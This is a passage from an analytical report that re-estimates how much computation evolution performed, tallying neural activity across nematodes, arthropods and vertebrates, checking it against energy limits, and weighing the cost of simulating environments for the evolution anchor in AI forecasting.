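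This conversion turns Shulman and Bostrom's published range into 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP, and the corrected range starts at 3 × 10^41. The total does not depend on the one-year deadline, because a computer with ten years to finish could run at a tenth of the speed and perform the same number of operations.

| Tally | Neurons alive at a time | FLOP/s per neuron | Seconds | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
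| Cotra | 3 × 10^23 (implied) | 33 (implied) | 10^16 | 10^41 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, groups of neurons | 10^25 | 1 to 10 | 3 × 10^16 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, simple neurons | 10^25 | 1,000 | 3 × 10^16 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, Hodgkin–Huxley | 10^25 | 1.2 million | 3 × 10^16 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, multicompartmental | 10^25 | 1.2 to 12 billion | 3 × 10^16 | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 |

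Cotra's total lies just below the corrected range, but its closeness to the low end is partly a coincidence. Shulman and Bostrom assume about thirty times as many neurons and three times as many seconds as Cotra does, but their least demanding model offsets most of this by assigning each neuron a thirtieth as much computation. If they had used Cotra's 33 FLOP/s per neuron, their total would have been 10^43, a hundred times hers. The rest of the spread comes from the computation assumed per neuron, which varies by ten orders of magnitude within their estimate.

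The figure for FLOP/s per neuron can't be chosen freely, because whatever makes an insect neuron computationally demanding to simulate makes a human neuron demanding too. A human brain has just under 10^11 neurons. At the multicompartmental model's 12 billion FLOP/s per neuron, matching one brain would take about 10^21 FLOP/s, a million times Cotra's estimate of 10^15. At 1 FLOP/s per neuron, it would take only 10^11 FLOP/s, a ten-thousandth of her estimate. Matching her estimate requires about 10^4 FLOP/s per human neuron, and applying that figure to all 10^25 neurons would bring the total to 3 × 10^45 FLOP.

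But using the same number of operations per neuron for every animal overestimates the computation done by small animals, whose neurons have fewer synapses. A nematode neuron has about 25 synapses, while a human one has thousands. Cotra's figures work out to between one and ten operations per synapse per second for both worms and humans, which makes them easier to defend than any single figure per neuron. Someone who still prefers the top of Shulman and Bostrom's range, because they think the fine detail of neurons matters to thinking, should also multiply Cotra's estimate for the human brain by a million. This would raise every other anchor based on the brain's processing power as well.

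## Checking the counts of animals, neurons and years

Cotra took her number of nematodes from a blog post of amateur estimates, and Shulman and Bostrom deliberately rounded up their number of insects. Ecologists have since published global counts based on thousands of samples, and neuroscientists have mapped the whole brain of a fruit fly. These measurements put the total neural computation at about 6 × 10^41 FLOP, six times Cotra's figure, though this could easily be off by a factor of a hundred in either direction. Nematodes probably contribute less than half of the total.

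### Nematodes on land and at sea

The best count of soil nematodes is 4.4 × 10^20, give or take 0.64 × 10^20, in the top 15 centimetres of soil outside Antarctica. It comes from van den Hoogen, Geisen and colleagues (2019), in *Soil nematode abundance and functional group composition at a global scale*. They gathered microscope counts of nematodes in 6,759 soil samples from every continent and trained a statistical model to predict nematode density from 73 maps of climate, soil and vegetation. They then applied the model to all land outside Antarctica and added up the results.

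That margin is narrower than the real uncertainty. At locations held back from the training data, the model explained only 43% of the variation in density. Errors at single sites tend to cancel in a global sum, but errors in the same direction don't, and several tend to make the total too low. The total leaves out deeper soil and the leaf litter of tropical forests, where nematodes can be dense, and in some samples extraction recovered fewer than half of the worms. Density also varies widely from place to place. *A global database of soil nematode abundance and functional group composition* (van den Hoogen, Geisen and colleagues, 2020) describes the expanded dataset, in which the average is about 2,700 worms per 100 grams of dry soil but the median is only 860. A minority of very rich soils therefore holds most of the worms, and the total depends on sampling those soils well.

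However, about 39% of the worms live in boreal forest and tundra, where the ground is frozen for much of the year, and frozen worms do no computation. A fair range for the number active at any time is 2 × 10^20 to 10^21, with Cotra's 10^21 at the top.

Nobody seems to have made a comparable count of nematodes on the seafloor, but a rough one is possible. Wei, Rowe and colleagues (2010), in *Global Patterns and Predictions of Seafloor Biomass Using Random Forests*, compiled 1,148 measurements of the density of meiofauna, the animals small enough to slip through a half-millimetre sieve. Most of these are usually nematodes. Their fitted line is

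log10(animals per square metre) = 5.73 − 0.000125 × depth in metres

At the ocean's average depth of about 3,700 metres, this gives 185,000 animals per square metre, or 7 × 10^19 across the 3.6 × 10^14 square metres of seafloor. Biomass gives a similar answer. Wei and colleagues attribute 12.9% of 110 million tonnes of living carbon to meiofauna, and their average animal at that depth contains about 0.14 micrograms of carbon, which implies 10^20 animals. Both estimates use the same database, so their agreement only checks the arithmetic. Still, the seafloor would need several times more animals than this to match the soil.

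### Arthropods

*The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* (Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues, 2023) estimates that there are about 10^19 soil arthropods, with an uncertainty of a factor of two in either direction. The estimate uses about 7,000 measurements from 500 sites. Most came from researchers who dug up a patch of soil and extracted the animals in it by hand or with a funnel. Rosenberg and colleagues averaged the densities within each type of habitat, such as desert or boreal forest, and multiplied by its area. Arthropods above ground are larger but add little to the number. The samples over-represent rich countries and seasons when animals are plentiful.

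Shulman and Bostrom also used a population of 10^19, which is right, but they assumed that each animal had as many neurons as a fruit fly. That neuron count is too high for most of the animals, because more than 95% of those that Rosenberg and colleagues counted are mites and springtails, most of them far smaller than a fly. The rest, including ants, termites, beetles and spiders, number fewer than 5 × 10^17, of which about 5 × 10^16 are ants.

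The larger animals still matter because they are much heavier and have much bigger nervous systems. Mites and springtails together make up only about a fifth of the soil arthropods' 200 million tonnes of dry weight. If the other soil arthropods number 2 × 10^17, their average dry weight is nearly a milligram, about what Rosenberg and colleagues give for an ant. A nervous system on the scale of a fruit fly's is a reasonable guess for such an animal.

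### Zooplankton, fish and land vertebrates

Counts of animals that swim are much less reliable, but their numbers can be estimated from body size. Hatton, Heneghan and colleagues (2021), in *The global ocean size spectrum from bacteria to whales*, found that most tenfold ranges of body size in the ocean contain about the same total weight of living things, close to a billion tonnes. Dividing that weight by a typical body weight for the range gives an estimate of the number of organisms in it.

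Many copepods, which make up much of the animal plankton, weigh between 10 and 100 micrograms. A billion tonnes of organisms weighing 30 micrograms each would contain 3 × 10^19 organisms. Not all are animals, so this is closer to an upper bound than to a best guess. Reducing Suffering estimates at least 10^18 marine arthropods, which serves as a lower bound, and 10^19 is a plausible middle estimate. The next smaller size range would contain ten times as many organisms, but many would be single cells or larvae with very small nervous systems.

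The same division gives 3 × 10^14 organisms weighing a few grams each, some fraction of which are fish. Reducing Suffering gives a lower bound of 10^13 for marine vertebrates and a range of 10^11 to 10^14 for wild land vertebrates (mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians). That range is too wide to be used as a count, but the tally is not very sensitive to the number of land vertebrates.

### What a nervous system computes

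Carlsmith's range for the human brain is the usual starting point for converting neurons into FLOP. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to do everything the brain does, given the right software. His main method multiplies three numbers:

- The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses.
- Each receives 0.1 to 1 signals per second on average. Neurons can fire more than a hundred times a second, but the brain's energy supply couldn't support that for long. One study he relies on used energy costs to estimate an average of 0.16 for the cortex.
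- Each signal costs 1 to 100 FLOP. A single addition is enough if a signal simply raises or lowers the voltage of the next neuron. The high end leaves room for a published estimate of 40 FLOP, which tracks how the effect builds and fades, and for processes nobody has identified yet.

The product runs from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks this range can also cover learning and what determines whether a neuron fires. After consulting more than thirty experts, he judged it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough for the brain's tasks, and put the chance that they require more than 10^21 at under 10%. His largest doubt about firing concerns dendrites, the branches where a neuron receives signals. Applying one model of a single cortical neuron to the whole brain would require 10^21 FLOP/s.

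Dividing his range by the number of synapses gives 0.1 to 100 FLOP/s per synapse, with a geometric mean of about 3. *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, so at 3 FLOP/s per connection the worm performs about 2 × 10^4 FLOP/s, which is close to Cotra's figure of 10^4.

Converting by neuron gives a figure 350 times Cotra's. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, so 10^15 FLOP/s is about 12,000 FLOP/s per neuron. At that rate, a worm's 302 neurons would perform 3.5 × 10^6 FLOP/s. Converting by synapse seems better, because a worm's neurons have so few synapses.

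But the computation needed to determine whether a neuron fires doesn't shrink with the number of synapses. If a simulation has to update every neuron a thousand times a second, whether or not it receives input, the updates can take more computation than the synapses. Carlsmith's default for this step is a simplified neuron model that takes 13 FLOP per millisecond, or 13,000 FLOP/s per neuron. The table compares the two ways of counting.

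| Animal | Neurons | Synapses | FLOP/s at 3 per synapse | FLOP/s at 13,000 per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 302 | 7,000 | 2 × 10^4 | 4 × 10^6 |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | 5 × 10^7 | 1.5 × 10^8 | 2 × 10^9 |
| Honeybee | just under 10^6 | 3 × 10^8 | 10^9 | 10^10 |
| Mouse | 7 × 10^7 | 3 × 10^11 | 10^12 | 10^12 |
| Human | 8.6 × 10^10 | 3 × 10^14 | 10^15 | 10^15 |

The fruit fly's numbers come from the FlyWire consortium's 2024 wiring diagram of a female's brain. A 2025 map of a male's brain and nerve cord contains about 167,000 neurons. The honeybee's synapse count is an extrapolation from the fly's roughly 360 synapses per neuron, and the mouse's synapse count could be off by a factor of three.

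The two methods agree for a human or a mouse but differ by a factor of about 200 for a worm, so a good estimate for the human brain can't show which method is right for the worm. Evidence from the worm doesn't resolve this either. Most of its neurons signal through gradual changes in voltage, so a count of pulses per synapse describes them only loosely. Researchers have had its wiring diagram since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real animal across a wide range of situations.

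Paul Christiano suggested to Carlsmith that a simulation could also reduce the computation needed for firing decisions by collecting a neuron's inputs over a stretch of time and then working out all its pulses for that stretch at once. If that works, computation per synapse is the better guide even for small animals. The recalculated tally below uses that measure, then shows how the result changes if it is the wrong one.

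### Six hundred million years of unknown populations

The date of the first neurons is uncertain because nervous tissue rarely fossilises, but the uncertainty matters little. The oldest clear trails of crawling animals are about 560 million years old, while estimates based on rates of genetic change can put the first animals 200 million years earlier. Any date in this range is within about a third of Cotra's 600 million years.

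Zoologists also disagree about whether neurons arose once or twice. Comb jellies, transparent sea animals that swim by beating rows of tiny hairs, have neurons, and sponges don't. If sponges branched off from all other animals first, neurons could have arisen once, after the split. If comb jellies branched off first, then either the common ancestor of all animals had neurons and sponges lost them, or comb jellies evolved theirs separately. A second origin would be evidence about how easily neurons evolve, but it would hardly change the total, because the earliest animals with neurons account for only a small part of it.

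The populations since then are a much bigger problem. Cotra's assumption of roughly constant numbers can't hold for soil nematodes over the whole period. Van den Hoogen and colleagues found that soil characteristics, including organic carbon, are the strongest influence on local nematode numbers. There was little organic soil before plants spread across the land between about 450 and 400 million years ago, and the northern forests and tundra that now hold the largest share of nematodes are younger still. Ants and termites have existed for at most a quarter of the time since the first neurons appeared.

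Recent losses have the opposite effect. Hatton and colleagues found that human activity has greatly depleted the largest sea animals, so estimates based on today's oceans are too low for earlier ones.

Fossils can't fill this gap, because a worm a millimetre long almost never leaves one. Genetic variation is also a weak guide to population size, because it rises far less with population size than theory predicts. *Quantifying the relationship between genetic diversity and population size* (2021) examines this mismatch, which is known as Lewontin's paradox. The study had to approximate even present-day population sizes, and checked its approximations against estimates of each group's total biomass.

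The simplest way to handle all this is to estimate how many years of today's populations would equal the whole of history. A natural high value is 600 million years, or 2 × 10^16 seconds, though it isn't a strict maximum because some past ages may have supported more animals than today. One hundred million years, or 3 × 10^15 seconds, is a low value. Cotra's rounded 10^16 seconds, about 320 million years, is a sensible middle value.

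### The tally recalculated

Each row below multiplies the number of animals by the number of synapses per animal and by 3 FLOP/s per synapse. Cells with three numbers show the low, central and high values.

| Group | Animals alive | Synapses per animal | Low FLOP/s | Central FLOP/s | High FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soil nematodes | 2 × 10^20; 4.4 × 10^20; 10^21 | 7,000 | 4 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^25 |
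| Seafloor nematodes | 3 × 10^19; 10^20; 3 × 10^20 | 7,000 | 6 × 10^23 | 2 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 |
| Mites and springtails | 5 × 10^18; 10^19; 2 × 10^19 | 3 × 10^4; 3 × 10^5; 4 × 10^6 | 5 × 10^23 | 9 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^26 |
| Ants, termites and other larger land arthropods | 5 × 10^16; 2 × 10^17; 5 × 10^17 | 5 × 10^6; 5 × 10^7; 10^8 | 8 × 10^23 | 3 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| Copepods and other zooplankton | 10^18; 10^19; 3 × 10^19 | 3 × 10^4; 3 × 10^5; 4 × 10^6 | 9 × 10^22 | 9 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^26 |
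| Marine fish | 10^13; 10^14; 10^15 | 3 × 10^9; 10^10; 3 × 10^10 | 9 × 10^22 | 3 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^25 |
| Land vertebrates | 10^11; 3 × 10^12; 10^14 | 3 × 10^10; 10^11; 3 × 10^11 | 9 × 10^21 | 9 × 10^23 | 9 × 10^25 |
| All groups | | | 6 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^25 | 10^27 |

The synapse counts for mites, springtails and zooplankton are the weakest numbers here. They assume 1,000, 3,000 or 10,000 neurons, in line with Shulman and Bostrom's "few thousand" for the smallest insects, and 30 to 400 synapses per neuron, which is roughly the range from worms to flies. The vertebrate rows are based on something like a small fish and a range of animals up to a mouse. Humans are left out because, for most of their history, there were too few of them to affect the total.

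In the central column, nematodes contribute 18% of the total and land arthropods about 60%. Most of the arthropod share comes from the larger arthropods, even though nematodes outnumber them by more than two thousand to one. Nematodes dominate only in the low column, where the arthropods have very simple nervous systems. In the high column, the nematode share falls to about 3%.

The answer changes again if every neuron needs 13,000 FLOP/s regardless of how many synapses it has. The table's central populations contain about 2.5 × 10^23 neurons, nearly two-thirds of them in nematodes, so nematodes would do nearly two-thirds of the computation. The total would rise to 3 × 10^27 FLOP/s. Cotra's view that worms do most of the computation is therefore easiest to defend with this counting method, which she didn't use and which would give a total far above hers.

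The neuron count is close to the 3 × 10^23 that Cotra's inputs imply, but about a fortieth of Shulman and Bostrom's 10^25. Most of the latter difference comes from the factor of ten they added for animals other than insects. Most of the rest comes from treating mites and springtails as if they had as many neurons as flies.

Over 10^16 seconds, the central estimate of 6 × 10^25 FLOP/s adds up to 6 × 10^41 FLOP. Uncertainty about the animals and their synapses could move that total by a factor of about 10 or 15 either way, and uncertainty about the computation per synapse could move it by a factor of 30 either way. Uncertainty about the history of populations could lower it by a factor of three or raise it by a factor of two. If every input were at its lowest, the total would be 6 × 10^38 FLOP, and if every input were at its highest, 6 × 10^44. The errors are unlikely to all run in one direction,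 and if the three uncertainties are independent, a more realistic range is 10^40 to 10^44.

More soil samples would barely narrow this range, because the number of nematodes is already known more precisely than any other input. Counting the neurons and synapses in a typical mite and a typical copepod would help more, because the table uses guesses for those numbers. A working simulation of *C. elegans* would help most, because it would show how much computation it takes to simulate a small nervous system.

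## Estimates from energy and from computation outside brains

An energy estimate can check the neural tally without counting animals. Nervous systems run on food, nearly all food comes from sunlight, and the amount of sunlight the Earth absorbs is known much more precisely than the number of mites. However, converting joules into FLOP is difficult.

### Landauer's limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information has a minimum energy cost. To erase a bit is to set it to 0 whatever it was before. Two possible starting states become one, and the lost distinction has to reappear as disorder in the surroundings, which means heat. The least energy that can erase one bit is

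E = k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, T is the temperature in kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At 300 K, roughly the temperature of the Earth's surface, the limit is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, so one joule could erase at most 3.5 × 10^20 bits.

Kempes, Wolpert and colleagues (2017) give the modern form of Landauer's limit in *The thermodynamic efficiency of computations made in cells*. The minimum work is kT times the drop in uncertainty about the system's state. Erasing a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 gives a drop of ln 2, while erasing a bit that was almost certainly 0 takes less work. An operation whose input can be worked out from its output loses no information, so it has no minimum work. The limit therefore doesn't strictly cap how much arithmetic a given amount of energy can support, although real computers and brains constantly discard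 information and use far more energy than the limit requires.

### Erdil's estimate

Erdil treated the whole Earth as a computer with an energy budget of 4 × 10^24 joules a year, the sunlight the planet absorbs. UCAR, a consortium for atmospheric research, calculates that the Earth intercepts 174 petawatts of sunlight, or 5.5 × 10^24 joules a year, and that about 30% of this reflects back into space.

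According to Ahuja and Schmidt, he began with the limit at 3 K, about the temperature of empty space, which gives the largest possible number of erasures. He then reduced that number.

| Step | Effect | Running result |
|---|---|---|
| Bit erasures at 3 K | | 10^47 a year |
| The Earth's surface is at about 300 K | ÷ 10^2 | 10^45 a year |
| One FLOP takes 100 to 1,000 bit erasures | ÷ 10^2 to 10^3 | 10^42 to 10^43 FLOP a year |
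| Physical systems use far more energy than the limit | ÷ 10^4 to 10^5 | 10^37 to 10^39 FLOP a year |
| Most of the energy plays no part in evolution | ÷ 10^2 to 10^3 | 10^34 to 10^37 FLOP a year |
| A billion years | × 10^9 | 10^43 to 10^46 FLOP |

Erdil used 10^36 FLOP a year, towards the upper end, for a total of 10^45 FLOP. In *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, he calls this figure "sufficiently big to be safe", before any correction for luck.

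The human brain provides a check on the two middle discounts, which look like guesses. It runs on about 20 watts, enough to erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits a second at body temperature. Carlsmith calls this way of capping the brain's FLOP/s the "limit method" in his report for Open Philanthropy. If the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s, it uses enough energy per FLOP to erase 7 million bits. Erdil's two discounts multiply to between one million and 100 million, so he in effect assumed that evolution computed about as efficiently as a human brain.

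Each discount is harder to check separately. The forum post *AI timelines on the precipice* counts 409 logical operations in a circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers, which is within Erdil's range, though multiplication takes thousands. One commenter on Erdil's post objected to comparing brains with the limit for a single switch, because most of the energy in real computers goes into moving signals along wires. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes a similar defence of the brain's efficiency. The outcome of this dispute wouldn't change Erdil's total much, since the brain's 20 watts already include its wiring.

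### Ahuja and Schmidt's recalculation

Ahuja and Schmidt thought Landauer's limit was far too generous and replaced it with human efficiency. Their "brain energy approach" divides the brain's FLOP/s by the brain's power use, and their "caloric approach" divides it by the whole body's power use, about 100 watts. They reasoned that a joule in a human must yield more computation than the average joule of sunlight, most of which only warms air, rock and water, so applying human efficiency to all sunlight should give an upper bound. Their upper bounds were 6 × 10^40 FLOP using the brain's power and 2 × 10^40 using the body's, both below Cotra's 10^41.

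The stated inputs give much larger numbers. A billion years of absorbed sunlight is 4 × 10^33 joules. A brain that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts performs 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule, which makes the total 2 × 10^47 FLOP. Using the whole body's 100 watts instead lowers the total to 4 × 10^46 FLOP. Both results are more than two million times the published bounds and well above Cotra's figure.

Ahuja and Schmidt evidently applied a further discount. Their best guesses are 8.67 × 10^37 FLOP for the brain and 1.79 × 10^37 FLOP for the body. Multiplying all the sunlight that reaches the Earth (1.734 × 10^17 watts) by 10^16 seconds and by human efficiency gives 8.67 × 10^46 and 1.79 × 10^46 FLOP. The best guesses are exactly a billionth of these figures, while the upper bounds imply a discount factor of about a million. Neither their report nor the formulas at the front of their spreadsheet, *Thermodynamic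 approaches to calculating the compute cost of evolution*, explain these factors. Ahuja and Schmidt published the work as a draft that might not be fully fact-checked.

The discount may represent the share of sunlight that ends up powering computation, which would be sensible to include. But the bound of 2 × 10^40 would then depend almost entirely on that share. Without a reason for choosing a millionth, the calculation does not justify lowering Cotra's figure.

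### From sunlight to nervous tissue

Following energy through the food chain gives an estimate of the share. The arithmetic is original to this report and uses round figures. Plants, algae and photosynthetic bacteria fix about 100 billion tonnes of carbon a year beyond what they burn themselves. Living matter holds about 40,000 joules per gram of carbon, so this comes to 4 × 10^21 joules a year, about a thousandth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Bacteria and fungi break down most of this material, and animals burn perhaps a tenth.

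A human at rest spends about a fifth of their energy on the brain, but most vertebrates spend only a few per cent, and there is little evidence for mites and worms. The central column below assumes 5%. The ceiling assumes that all animals spend the same share of their energy on nervous tissue as humans do.

| Step | Central | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Energy fixed each year | 4 × 10^21 J | 4 × 10^21 J |
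| Share that animals burn | 10% | 30% |
| Share of that used by nervous tissue | 5% | 20% |
| Years at today's level | 320 million | 600 million |
| Total energy used by nervous tissue | 6 × 10^27 J | 1.4 × 10^29 J |
| FLOP at the human brain's efficiency | 3 × 10^41 | 7 × 10^42 |

The central result is half of the 6 × 10^41 FLOP obtained by counting animals and synapses. This agreement supports the counts, but it is not evidence about whether a human brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, because both totals rise and fall with that assumption. The high column of the animal count, 10^27 FLOP/s, is nearly three times what the ceiling allows. At the brain's efficiency it would need about 2 × 10^13 watts, more than the 1.3 × 10^13 watts that all animals use in the central case.

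The energy supply is also relevant to whether computation should be assigned by synapse or by neuron. Counting 13,000 FLOP/s for every neuron gave 3 × 10^27 FLOP/s, which at the human brain's energy efficiency would take nearly half of the energy plants fix. Worm neurons can't use that much energy. They could still take that much computation to simulate, since the computation needed to imitate a cell has no fixed relation to the energy the cell uses.

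The ceiling could be too low, because small nervous systems have short wiring and may get more computation from a joule than a human brain does. If they got ten times as much, the ceiling would be 7 × 10^43 FLOP.

### Computation inside cells

Erdil's 10^45 allows for more than neurons, and living things also process information in other ways. Ribosomes build proteins in cells by reading a genetic message and adding the matching amino acid, one of twenty, to a growing chain. Kempes and colleagues treat this as writing a string in a twenty-letter alphabet. Picking one letter takes at least kT × ln 20, or 1.2 × 10^-20 joules. A ribosome uses four molecules of ATP, the cell's energy carrier, for each letter, and Kempes and colleagues conclude that its energy use is within about an order of magnitude of the minimum.

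A ribosome uses four molecules of ATP, or roughly 3 × 10^-19 joules, to add one amino acid to a protein. A brain uses 2 × 10^-14 joules per FLOP, enough energy for a ribosome to add tens of thousands of amino acids. If one counts each addition as an operation, cells perform far more operations per joule than brains do.

*An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere* (Landenmark, Forgan and Cockell, 2015) multiplies the number of cells in each major group of organisms by the average size of its genome, for a total of 5.3 × 10^37 base pairs, the letters of the genetic code. Cells transcribe DNA, or copy it into RNA, at about 30 bases a second. If all the world's DNA were being transcribed at once, that would be about 10^39 operations a second, more than ten trillion times the neural tally of 6 × 10^25 FLOP/s.

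Landenmark and colleagues present this as a potential rate and stress that nobody knows what fraction of DNA is active at a time. The fraction must be tiny because transcription takes so much energy. The enzyme that transcribes DNA gives off about 10 kT of heat per base, according to Kurian (2025), in *Computational capacity of life in relation to the universe*. At 10 kT per base, transcribing all DNA at once would take about 500 times the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Even if organisms spent all the energy from photosynthesis on transcription, including the energy plants use themselves, they could transcribe fewer than 10^34 bases a second, a limit still a hundred million times the neural rate.

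Kurian's own estimate goes much further. Protein fibres inside cells contain networks of tryptophan, a light-absorbing molecule. Experiments by his group indicate that many of these molecules can share a single ultraviolet photon and release its energy together, faster than any one of them could alone. Kurian counts each such event as a possible operation, at up to 10^13 a second for each fibre. He assumes 100 fibres in every cell of every plant, animal, fungus and other organism whose cells have nuclei. This gives about 10^41 operations a second. He puts the total over the age of the Earth at 10^60, but his inputs multiply to about 7 × 10^58.

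These are speed limits, and he describes them as the most computation that life can have performed. He calculates that a human brain working at his maximum would give off up to 10^5 watts, 5,000 times what a real brain uses. The experiments show that the fibres can emit light collectively, but not that cells use the effect to process information or that it helped any animal survive.

Kurian also estimates the computation done by neurons alone, from the total weight of animals and the share of that weight that is brain. He gets about 10^25 operations a second, the same as Cotra's rate. He assumes fewer neurons than her inputs imply, but that each one performs 1,000 operations a second.

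### Which processes belong in the total

The gap between 10^41 and 10^60 comes mostly from different definitions of computing. Kurian assumes that all physical systems process information and therefore compute. Scharf and Witkowski (2023), in *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone From the Bottom Up with Computational Zones*, use a similarly broad definition, under which a molecule that folds or moves can be computing. This breadth suits their aim of finding a measure of life that would apply to any chemistry. Kempes and colleagues use a stricter definition, which counts a biological process if it is reliable and repeatable, and especially if it can clearly be modelled as a digital operation. It includes protein building and transcription but excludes a rock rolling downhill, which the broad definition would count.

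For the evolution anchor, the relevant test is whether a rerun of evolution would have to reproduce a process, and in how much detail. Neither definition quite matches this test. Kurian writes that most operations in the universe, including those in living things, determine only the motion of the particles themselves. An engineer has no reason to repeat these operations unless intelligence depends on them. For example, a few equations can predict where a rock will land without tracking its atoms. Applied without limit, the broad definition leads to simulating matter atom by atom.

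Gene activity is a harder case because genes build the brain and keep it running, and they are what natural selection changes. Suppose a simulation tracked 20,000 genes in every animal cell and updated each gene once a minute with three operations. It would need 1,000 FLOP/s per cell. Landenmark and colleagues' figures imply about 10^26 animal cells, so the whole simulation would need 10^29 FLOP/s, nearly 2,000 times the neural tally. Over 10^16 seconds, it would use 10^45 FLOP, which matches Erdil's figure.

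Most of that work would be redundant. Millions of liver cells do nearly the same thing, so one calculation could stand for all of them. A simulation could also replace the growth of an embryo with a short set of rules for wiring a brain, if mutations to the rules still produced useful variation. These shortcuts are good reasons to leave most cellular chemistry out of the total, but the reasons are weaker for the earliest animals, which had very few neurons.

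Energy limits what happened in nature but not the work of simulating it, so it can't determine how much detail a rerun needs. Ahuja and Schmidt make this point about Erdil's estimate. Simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself used. For example, a small protein can fold in a fraction of a second, while a computer that follows every atom may need days. At a given efficiency, the Earth's energy budget caps the computation evolution could have performed, but a faithful simulation of the same history could exceed that cap.

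## What it would cost to simulate an environment for evolution

Sempere objects to the 10^41 figure because a neuron's activity depends on what the animal senses, so recomputing the history of nervous systems also requires computing something for the animals to sense. He thinks the error could run to "many, many orders of magnitude". Alexey Guzey, who reviewed his post, noted that tracking which neurons fired takes far less computation than tracking everything the animals could observe. But an engineer can't know which neurons should fire without first computing the animals' surroundings, since no recording of the Cambrian seas exists to copy from.

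### What a rerun needs besides brains

Jennifer Lin made a broader version of the objection in *A review of the Bio Anchors report* (April 2022). According to Ahuja and Schmidt, she argues that the count of neural computation omits at least three things needed for rerunning evolution: a complex environment, bodies to connect each brain to it, and a wide enough space of architectures (the brain designs the search can reach).

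Simulating the environment and the bodies adds computation to every simulated second, while the space of architectures determines how long the search takes and whether it can succeed. Lin lists features of brains that the AI systems of 2020 mostly lacked: signals that run backwards as well as forwards through the network, more complicated rules for updating each neuron, and wiring that changes during an animal's life. Too narrow a space may exclude anything like a human brain, in which case the search will fail however long it runs, but if the space is too wide, the search may never reach one. She suggests that trying every point on a grid across the space would give an upper bound on the computation, but that requires specifying the space first, which she doubts anyone knows how to do.

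One reader of her review replied that the disagreement came down to prior beliefs. He read Lin as giving about a 50% chance that the brain depends on some architecture that current methods can't reach, and Cotra as giving about 10%. He thought 5% was generous, given how far AI had already come with simple architectures. His argument about AI is reasonable, but it is based on the record of AI research, so it can't restore the guarantee that rerunning evolution was supposed to provide.

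Lin is less worried about the environment and doesn't expect simulating it to hold up progress, since virtual reality was already good. She thinks it could take a significant fraction of the computation in a rerun of evolution, but she doesn't estimate how much.

### Three published figures

The lowest figure, 5 × 10^27 FLOP, is for running 10^16 seconds of Minecraft, a game in which players dig, build and fight in a landscape made of blocks. Sempere got the game's computing rate, 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, by adding the peak speeds of the recommended processor and graphics card.

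For a more realistic world, Ahuja and Schmidt used a model of the global atmosphere that ran on the Earth Simulator, a Japanese supercomputer with a peak speed of 4.1 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Running that machine for 10^16 seconds takes 4 × 10^29 FLOP. They note that the true requirement would be lower, because programs never use a machine's full speed and the simulation runs faster than real time. By their figures, the model needed 4 × 10^16 FLOP to simulate one day of weather, and 10^16 seconds contain about 1.2 × 10^11 days, so the whole history takes about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the same as for Minecraft. Sempere mentions a newer weather computer that cost £1.2 billion and runs at 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Running it at full speed for all 10^16 seconds would still add less than a hundred-millionth to 10^41 FLOP.

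Simulating a planet could still take more computation than running a video game. Atmospheric models compute wind and rain over cells several kilometres wide, which is too coarse to represent a worm burrowing or smelling its surroundings.

The highest figure comes from Meandering Moose, whose *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* argues that neurons deserve no special place in the sum. When a person learns, each neural computation changes the brain that is doing the learning. When a species evolves, the thing that changes is the DNA, and an animal's thoughts matter only as far as they affect how many offspring it leaves. Its heart, its gut and the weather matter in the same way. Meandering Moose therefore proposes simulating molecules, at one operation per atom per second:

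10^28 atoms per person × 10^10 people × 10^6 for other life and the environment × 10^16 seconds = 10^60 FLOP

The post gives 10^70, but its inputs multiply to 10^60. Ahuja and Schmidt object that the factor of a million is unexplained, that arguably not every atom in every human mattered to the development of intelligence, and that one operation per atom per second is far too few, because every atom interacts with its neighbours. The operation rate is the largest of these errors. Simulations of molecules usually advance in steps of about a femtosecond, or 10^-15 seconds. With 1,000 operations per atom at each step, the total would be 10^78 FLOP. The count of 10^44 atoms may also be too low, because that is roughly the number in the atmosphere, and the oceans hold about a thousand times as many.

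Meandering Moose doesn't expect anyone to need this much computation, and gives the figure as a reason to be less certain about the bound drawn from evolution. The premise about DNA is right, but it doesn't imply that a simulation must model atoms. A simulation has to reproduce how a change in the genes alters the number of offspring, and coarse rules may predict that well enough.

### How many animals share a world

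The Minecraft figure assumes one game for the entire history of life. Suppose instead that each of Cotra's 10^21 nematodes has a game to itself:

- One shared game: 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 5 × 10^27 FLOP
- One game per animal: 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s × 10^21 animals × 10^16 seconds = 5 × 10^48 FLOP

The shared game adds a negligible amount to 10^41, while the private games take 50 million times as much computation as the brains. The world is equally detailed in both cases, so the difference of 21 orders of magnitude comes entirely from sharing.

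Neither extreme is realistic, because no single game could hold 10^21 worms and worms don't need a landscape each. The environment takes as much computation as the worms' neurons when 50 million worms share a game. Ecologists have measured an average of about three million nematodes per square metre on land, so that many worms live in about 15 square metres of soil. The two amounts of computation are therefore equal if simulating every 15 square metres of ground takes as much computation as running one game of Minecraft.

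A worm's brain is so cheap that almost any private world costs more. Larger brains reverse the comparison.

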